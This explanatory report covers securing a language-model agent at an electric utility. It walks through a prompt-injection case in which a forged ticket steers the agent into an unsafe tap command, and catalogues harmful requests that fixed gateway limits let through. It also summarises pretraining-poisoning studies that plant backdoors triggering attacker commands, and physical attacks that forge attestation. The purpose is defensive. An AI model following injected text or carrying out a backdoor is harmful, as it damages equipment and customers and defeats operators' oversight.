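The tenets are a starting point for NIST's project and are not binding. How strictly an organisation applies them depends on how risky the agent's transactions are, the environment the agent operates in, and the data and tools it can use. The example utility would need to apply them much more strictly to the tap permission than to drafting work orders.

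NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its August post suggests that standards for passing limited authority along a chain of agents are still emerging, and that there may be none for deciding when to involve a person. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that the identity infrastructure agents rely on is "still maturing". NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products, then a practice guide with worked examples. Until then, a supplier that claims to "comply with the NIST tenets" should have to show how it meets each one, because there is no official test.

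### A deceived agent with a valid key

A contractor's stolen account is a hard case for any identity system. The attacker uses it to file a note telling the agent to raise feeder 12 by two steps, although the feeder's voltage is already 1.02. The agent acts on the note and signs the command with its own key. Its certificate is valid, and its token names the real supervisor. The gateway calculates that the voltage would rise to 1.0325, which is within the band, and passes the command on.

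The agent is now a confused deputy: it acts on a stranger's idea with the supervisor's authority, and the token records only the supervisor. ASD's ACSC describes a similar case in which an agent that installs security updates also has broad access to files. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, using a permission to delete logs that the insider does not have.

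According to Biometric Update, NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining four of its principles: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs. The combination matters because each principle is easy to defeat alone.

Least privilege limits an attack only if the agent's permissions are based on data the attacker cannot alter. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, allows a token to specify "feeder 12, at most two steps" instead of a general permission to move taps. But if the model chooses the feeder when it requests the token, a deceived model will request one for the feeder in the malicious note, and the authorisation server will issue it. The utility could instead issue tokens only for feeders where its own sensors have raised a low-voltage alarm. Feeder 12, at 1.02 per unit,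 would have no such alarm, so the attack would fail before it reached the gateway.

The utility could also require an operator's approval in any session where the agent has read a ticket, as it considered after the penetration test. The program that fetches tickets should mark these sessions, because the malicious note could cause the model not to report them. Most of the agent's useful work begins with a ticket and would be marked, so the utility has to choose rules it can tolerate every day.

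### What fixed limits stop and what they let through

The gateway in this table includes the fixes from the penetration test, so it counts steps per feeder and requires a new voltage reading before each move.

| A deceived agent's behaviour | Gateway's response | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for three steps at once | Refuses | None |
| Asks for a move above 1.05 | Refuses | None |
| Asks for eight steps up over 45 minutes | Permits | The feeder has no margin when demand drops |
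| Alternates two steps up and two down all day | Permits | The regulator wears out early |
| Raises 40 feeders together | Permits | Demand rises across the network |
| Makes no request when the voltage is low | Has nothing to check | Customers keep the low voltage |
| Leaves a warning out of a work order | Has nothing to check | Equipment fails |

Two steps every 15 minutes add up to 192 a day. If a regulator normally moves 20 steps a day, the attack causes almost ten times the usual wear without taking the voltage outside the band. The attack on 40 feeders works because many appliances use more power at a higher voltage. If demand rises 0.8% for each 1% of voltage, raising every feeder by 5% adds 4% to their total demand. That is 20 megawatts if they normally use 500, which could matter on the hottest afternoon of the year.

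More rules can also limit these attacks. A cap of 20 steps a day on each feeder would remove about 90% of the wear in the first example, and a cap on moves across all feeders would limit the rise in demand. But a feeder with a lot of rooftop solar might need 30 steps on a cloudy day. Once the agent reached the cap, the regulator's automatic controller would have to take over, which is acceptable if the controller works well.

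Limits on voltage and steps cannot catch every harmful request, because whether a command is right can depend on the situation. Raising a feeder from 0.98 to 0.9925 helps customers with dim lights, but is a mistake if a crew has asked the control room to leave that regulator alone. The gateway can block the move only if someone has entered the crew's request in a system it reads. It makes sense to think of the limits as capping the damage a harmful command can do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) includes a use case that treats access management as a safety system for agents that control physical equipment. OT engineers already think about protective relays in roughly this way.

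### Designs that separate the plan from the text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system designed to stop hostile text from changing what an agent does. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts values from untrusted text but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

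At the utility, the operator might ask the system to "deal with low-voltage complaints". The planning model, which has not seen any tickets, writes a program that takes a feeder number from each ticket, reads that feeder's voltage from the historian and requests one step up if the voltage is below 0.97. The reading model then opens the malicious note. The note can make it return the wrong feeder number, but can't add a tap request or change the threshold. Feeder 12 is at 1.02, so the program requests no change. A policy could also forbid any tap request whose direction or number of steps came from a ticket.

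Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CAISI also used. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Losing one task in 12 seems acceptable in return for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising an attack. But the guarantee covers only the policies someone has written, and it does not prevent a false statement in a ticket from reappearing in a work order.

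The loss in performance depends on how predictable the work is. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is harder because the agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. They also describe an attack that the separation doesn't prevent, in which false content on the screen steers the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. At the utility, a false voltage reading would similarly send the program into the branch that raises the tap.

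The example agent's tap requests are predictable enough to suit CaMeL. But the planning model can only allow for events it anticipates, so the agent would lose much of its ability to react to unexpected information in a ticket. If the useful plans are few and simple, an engineer could write them as ordinary software and use the language model only to read the tickets.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a check closer to a utility's equipment, built using recorded data from an experimental water treatment plant. When a forecast shows a tank about to overfill, a language model proposes three ways to drain it. A fixed program rejects any proposal that would add water, drain too fast or last too long. A forecasting model then estimates how high the water would rise under each remaining proposal, and the system picks the one with the lowest peak.

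In 15 trials with artificial sensor disturbances, the system prevented five overflows and executed no invalid action. It prevented four overflows with one older forecasting model in the same role and two with another. Because the top two results differ by only one trial and ten tanks overflowed even in the best case, the trials are weak evidence about which forecasting model is best.

Most of the safety probably came from the fixed program. Gopali and colleagues estimate the effect of a proposal by subtracting the drained water from the forecast. Any proposal that drains water therefore looks better than doing nothing, and the forecast can never show that draining is a mistake. In a real plant, draining could run a pump dry or make a second tank overflow. The trials also did not include prompt injection. The experiment is still a useful model for the gateway, which could reject impossible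 moves with fixed rules and then simulate the permitted ones. The simulation would need to include the ways a permitted move can go wrong.

### Approval by an operator

The main advantage of human approval over fixed limits is that an operator might know about the crew on feeder 12 and refuse the malicious request. Approval is most useful if the operator sees facts that the attacker did not write. If the screen shows the agent's explanation, "field crew requests higher voltage", the operator is reading the attacker's story. A better screen shows data from the gateway: voltage now 1.02, voltage afterwards 1.0325, no low-voltage alarm, session has read an outside ticket. The approval should cover that exact command and expire soon afterwards, so that nobody can reuse it for another move.

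The agent could send more requests than an operator can properly check. With 40 feeders and one request per feeder every 15 minutes, it could send 160 requests an hour. If each takes 90 seconds to check, an operator would need four hours to check one hour's requests. NIST warns that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this with attacks that send someone repeated login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. An attacker could cause this fatigue by filing many harmless tickets before the malicious one.

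Even if requests arrive at a comfortable pace, attacks may be too rare to keep operators alert. If the agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is malicious, an operator team sees a malicious request about every 25 days. Mixing in test requests, as in the simulator exercise for an advisory agent, would show operators bad requests more often.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This helps only if the agents fail independently. If a ticket deceives each of two independent agents 60% of the time, both approve the bad move 36% of the time. Two copies of the same model that read the same ticket will tend to fail together, so the figure could be close to 60%. A second agent that sees only the voltages and the proposed move would be much harder to deceive, although a fixed program could do most of that checking.

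Operators can also require human approval for fewer actions. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which AI turns contracts into network access rules and a person must approve high-risk identity changes. The companies first run each new policy without enforcing it, then introduce it gradually. They also feed the AI conflicting data to expose bad decisions. They have reported large time savings but no figures for how many bad policies these checks catch.

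NIST mentions another approach, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions. At the start of a shift, the operator could allow up to four steps on feeder 12 before 18:00, with the voltage between 0.98 and 1.02. The gateway would enforce the plan and ask the operator about anything outside it. The operator would then see the malicious request for 1.0325 among a few exceptions instead of 160 routine requests. A deceived agent could still waste the four steps, but it could not take the feeder above 1.02 without the operator's approval.

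Delay matters less for tap moves than for most control actions. If no operator answers within ten minutes, the gateway can refuse the request and leave the voltage to the regulator's automatic controller. A breaker that has to open during a fault cannot wait for an operator, so that decision should stay with the protective relay.

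## Protecting the model, its data and its hardware

The gateway's limits hold only while it runs the software the utility installed and nobody else has its keys. An intruder could copy those keys or replace the agent's model on the server, where TLS offers no protection.

### Stored data, data in transit and data in use

Stored data is on a disk or backup tape, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Each needs separate protection, because TLS protects data only until it reaches the receiving machine, and disk encryption protects it only until a program opens the file.

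Disk encryption protects data if someone steals a disk or finds an old backup. It does little against an intruder who has broken into the running server, because the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. It also fails if the server stores the key unprotected on the same disk, because a thief then gets both. The server could instead fetch the key from the control centre each time it starts, so a thief who stole the server couldn't read its disk, but then the server can't restart while the connection is down.

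Data in use is the hardest to protect, because an ordinary language model can only process unencrypted text. The ticket, the answer and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are all in memory at once. On a rented machine, the cloud provider's software or someone with physical access could read them.

| What the utility protects | What an attacker gains by reading it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
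|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An exact copy on which to practise attacks | An agent that misbehaves, perhaps only on a signal |
| Network diagrams | A list of targets and the routes to them | Crews and engineers who work from a false map |
| Sensor history | Knowledge of how each feeder responds | A failing transformer that looks healthy |
| Agent's memory | Customers' details, notes on equipment | A false note that affects every later session |
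| Logs | Knowledge of what the gateway refuses | A hidden intrusion |
| Keys | The power to act as the agent or the gateway | Trust in the attacker's own software |

ASD's ACSC warns that agents are attractive targets because they gather so much data in one place. The example utility can reduce this risk by keeping network diagrams away from the agent, which does not need them to draft a work order. If anyone can download the model, keeping its weights secret matters less, but the utility still has to check that nobody has changed them.

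### How signing and attestation work

A model's developer can sign it so that customers can detect changes:

1. The developer calculates a hash (fingerprint) of every file in the model and lists the hashes.
2. The developer signs the list with a private key.
3. The utility gets the matching public key by a separate route, such as with the contract.
4. Before loading the model, a program on the utility's server checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and stops if any of them differs.

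Changing a single weight changes the hash. But an intruder who controls the server can remove the program that does the checking. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware report which software is running. On a server with Intel and NVIDIA chips, it works roughly like this:

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor records hashes of the software it loads.
2. The utility's identity service sends the machine a new random number.
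3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the random number. Its signing key has a certificate that leads back to Intel.
4. The graphics chip (GPU), which runs most of the model, produces a similar report that leads back to NVIDIA.
5. The identity service checks both reports and compares the hashes with its approved list.
6. If they match, it gives the agent its one-hour certificate.

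This covers the model too only if the approved software contains the expected hashes of the weights and refuses to load any weights that don't match.

ASD's ACSC and its partners say in their guidance that agents should prove they are running "expected and unmodified code". A certificate alone shows that a program holds a key, not that the program is unchanged since the utility approved it. The agencies also warn about malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, and about tools that load new packages while running. Proof of the code's integrity, known as attestation, would expose an altered agent at its next start.

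Checking an agent's software against approved hashes before issuing it a certificate might miss a change made later, because the hashes describe the software at launch. The check also can't cover the agent's memory, which changes after every session, so an agent with a false note in its memory would still pass. Each legitimate update changes the hashes, and if an engineer forgets to approve the new ones, the agent gets no certificate and stops working.

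### A poisoned model passes every check

Attestation identifies software but does not show how it will behave. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the resulting weights in good faith, and the utility's server will correctly report that it is running them.

An attacker may be able to poison a language model with a small, fixed number of documents, however large its training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred such documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016%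 of the largest models' training data.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy but would be of little use against a utility. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three small models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", and the hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program.

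| Model size | Share of triggered prompts where at least one of 32 attempts ran the attacker's command |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

These figures look worse than single-attempt results would because each prompt was tried 32 times. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would succeed at least once. But a utility's agent might encounter the trigger many times a day, so testing with repeated attempts may be realistic.

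The backdoor also survived the clean training. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Such prose is hard to filter out. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The attack on the largest model still worked sometimes when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents.

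These models are much smaller than those a utility would probably use, and nobody has shown that the trend continues. The result is still worrying for testing at any model size, because on a standard set of clean commands the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command, and they did their ordinary work as well as unpoisoned ones. The example utility would learn nothing about a backdoor from three hundred clean results if none of its test tickets contained the trigger. Because a trigger can be an ordinary name, testers who replace customers' names to protect privacy should keep the real names of substations, suppliers and equipment.

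A utility that trains a model further on its own records has a similar problem. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, mattered most at this stage too. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that altered a tiny fraction of an agent's recorded sessions. The attack planted a backdoor and improved the agent's performance, so an evaluator would probably think the training had gone well.

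### Whether signed records of origin help

Developers can attach a signed record to each set of training data, showing who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it since. At the example utility, this would expose any edits an intruder made to the archive of old work orders after it was signed. If a supplier later turns out to be malicious, the utility can also find everything that supplier provided and retrain the model without it.

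Signed records help much less with text from the public web. In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the attacker publishes documents and waits for a developer to collect them. The records would correctly identify each document's source website, and the documents would be unaltered. A developer could accept only trusted sources, but a short list of trusted publishers can't supply enough text for large models.

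The utility therefore cannot rule out a backdoor and has to limit the damage one could do. If the agent's server can reach only a few approved addresses, the agent cannot download the attacker's program. If the backdoor instead causes needless tap requests, the gateway handles them like any other request from a deceived agent.

### Confidential computing and its cost

Confidential computing protects data in use. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory it encrypts with keys the machine's owner never has. The data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in the memory chips. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP can both protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to its GPUs and encrypts the links between chips.

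A cloud provider could then run the example agent's model without being able to read the tickets. Malicious tickets would still work.

The extra encryption slows the model, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the H100 on a rented cloud machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

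| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors | Under 10% in most tests |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 in the cloud | About 10% to 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, carefully configured | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30% to 40% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 11.5% to 21.1% and advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. Their gaps are percentages of the slower, confidential speed, so the table converts them to the share of normal throughput lost. Asad and Grunseid trace most of the penalty with standard software to the way it sends work to the GPU, which developers can fix. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they explain their method in detail and also publish the high figures. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested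 another NVIDIA GPU, the H200, also found that the penalty shrinks as the model handles more requests at once and longer inputs.

For the example utility, the delay hardly matters. In Wang and colleagues' worst fixed-rate result, complete answers took 27% longer, so a five-second answer would take about 6.4 seconds. A utility that wants to train its own model should also expect some overhead, which Asad and Grunseid measured at 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs.

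None of these figures shows whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid say they assume the security guarantee holds and measure only its overhead.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). All three attacks place a small circuit board between a server's memory and its socket. The earlier two worked only on DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5, so it affects the latest protected machines from Intel and AMD (SecurityWeek).

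*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the same root cause. To encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, the processors they target always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory cannot read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such patterns in *TEE.fail* to recover the secret key that certifies a processor's attestation reports. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

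With that key, an attacker can sign a false report from any computer. Chuang's team ran GPU work with no protection at all and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. An attacker could therefore buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, without touching the utility's server. The best defence is for the utility to accept reports only from individual processors it knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have begun to do this or to verify the machine's location.

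Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because neither company promises complete protection against someone with physical access. Both published advisories, but neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that a processor update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). TEE.fail did not require such an attack, because the stolen Intel key was enough.

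The vendors' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can open a server, but less so if a customer bought the protection to avoid having to trust the data centre's owner.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Keeping intruders out of the building does not prevent this attack, and the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover it. A utility that buys used or older servers should check which processor they contain.

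### The unattended substation

The example utility might want to put a server in a rural substation so that a model can keep working when the link to the control centre fails. The site has a fence, a camera and a padlock that offers little protection, and a crew would take two hours to arrive. An intruder could open the server on site, or take it away and work on it for months. Treating physical attacks as "out of scope" leaves the utility to provide the physical security itself.

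An intruder inside a substation can already damage the equipment by hand, so the server adds to the risk mainly if it holds something useful elsewhere. If all 60 of the utility's substations share one key, a single theft exposes them all. Giving each site its own key lets the utility revoke a stolen one without affecting the other 59 sites.

The substation server should hold only its own key, recent readings from its own feeders and perhaps a small predictive model. Network diagrams, customer details and the gateway's key for other sites should stay in the control centre. A switch that detects an open cabinet could erase the local key, although a false alarm would then require a site visit. Attestation is still worth using at the substation because it can reveal software that a remote intruder has altered, but the utility should not rely on it after a physical break-in.

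### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the utility would not have to trust the hardware with readable data, because the computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. Simple masking illustrates the idea. The utility wants a cloud provider to add two readings, 40 and 25. It adds the secret numbers 300 and 500 to them and sends 340 and 525. The provider returns the total, 865. The utility subtracts 800, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 65 without revealing either reading to the provider.

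This toy version can only add, but real schemes can also multiply, and a long enough series of additions and multiplications can approximate everything a language model does. But a model needs billions of these operations for each word, and each one takes far longer on encrypted numbers. The encryption also adds small errors that the computer must periodically remove, which is slow.

Chrapek and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption can slow computation by up to 10,000 times, and that even simple image recognition can take minutes. They consider the method impractical for language models. Their figure is a general upper estimate, not a measurement of a language model, but at that rate a two-second answer would take more than five and a half hours. They also point out that the method does not protect integrity, so a dishonest provider could return the result of a different calculation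 and the utility might not notice.

The method is more promising for small, fixed calculations, such as adding up several utilities' demand without revealing their individual figures. Of the two methods, only confidential computing is fast enough for the example agent.

### Cloud or on site

The example agent uses a language model on a provider's servers. The utility could instead run an open-weight model in its own building.

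| Question | Cloud-hosted model | Model on site |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the data? | The provider, unless confidential computing works as intended | The utility's own administrators, and anyone who breaks in |
| What happens if the internet fails? | The agent stops | The agent continues if it has power and its local data |
| Who installs security updates? | The provider, usually quickly | The utility |
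| Who decides when the model changes? | Often the provider | The utility |
| Can the utility check the weights? | Only through the provider's attestation | Yes, against the developer's signature |

CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outside parties host or control. They also warn that a foreign provider may have to obey its own government's orders, even against the customer's interests. A contract should therefore state where the provider stores the data and whether it may use that data to train models. Confidential computing reduces the exposure, but not if the provider keeps copies of the prompts in an ordinary log.

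Loss of connection is a more practical worry, because a storm that damages power lines may also cut the internet just as many outage tickets arrive. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether their products can work on site or without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If the example agent stopped, the regulators' automatic controllers would manage the voltage, but staff would have to write the work orders themselves. They should practise this occasionally, because otherwise they may have to do it for the first time during a storm.

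Patching is easier in the cloud. A provider with thousands of servers has staff who do little besides patching, while a utility may have one engineer who understands its AI server. If that server is cut off from the internet for safety, the engineer also has to carry each update in by hand. A model on site could easily end up running software with flaws that the provider would have fixed months earlier. But the utility can test each update before installing it and return to the old version if the agent misbehaves. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping this ability to roll back.

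A large cloud provider's data centre is also usually much better guarded than a utility's server room. Confidential computing is therefore strongest there, even though the utility has the least control over everything else.

A mix of cloud and on-site systems would suit the example utility best. The cloud model can read tickets and email after a program has removed customers' details, while the full sensor history and network diagrams stay on site. The gateway should be on site in any case, because the limits it enforces have to work without the internet. A smaller local model could take over the tickets during a storm, but the utility would have to test it separately, since it may be easier to mislead than the cloud model.
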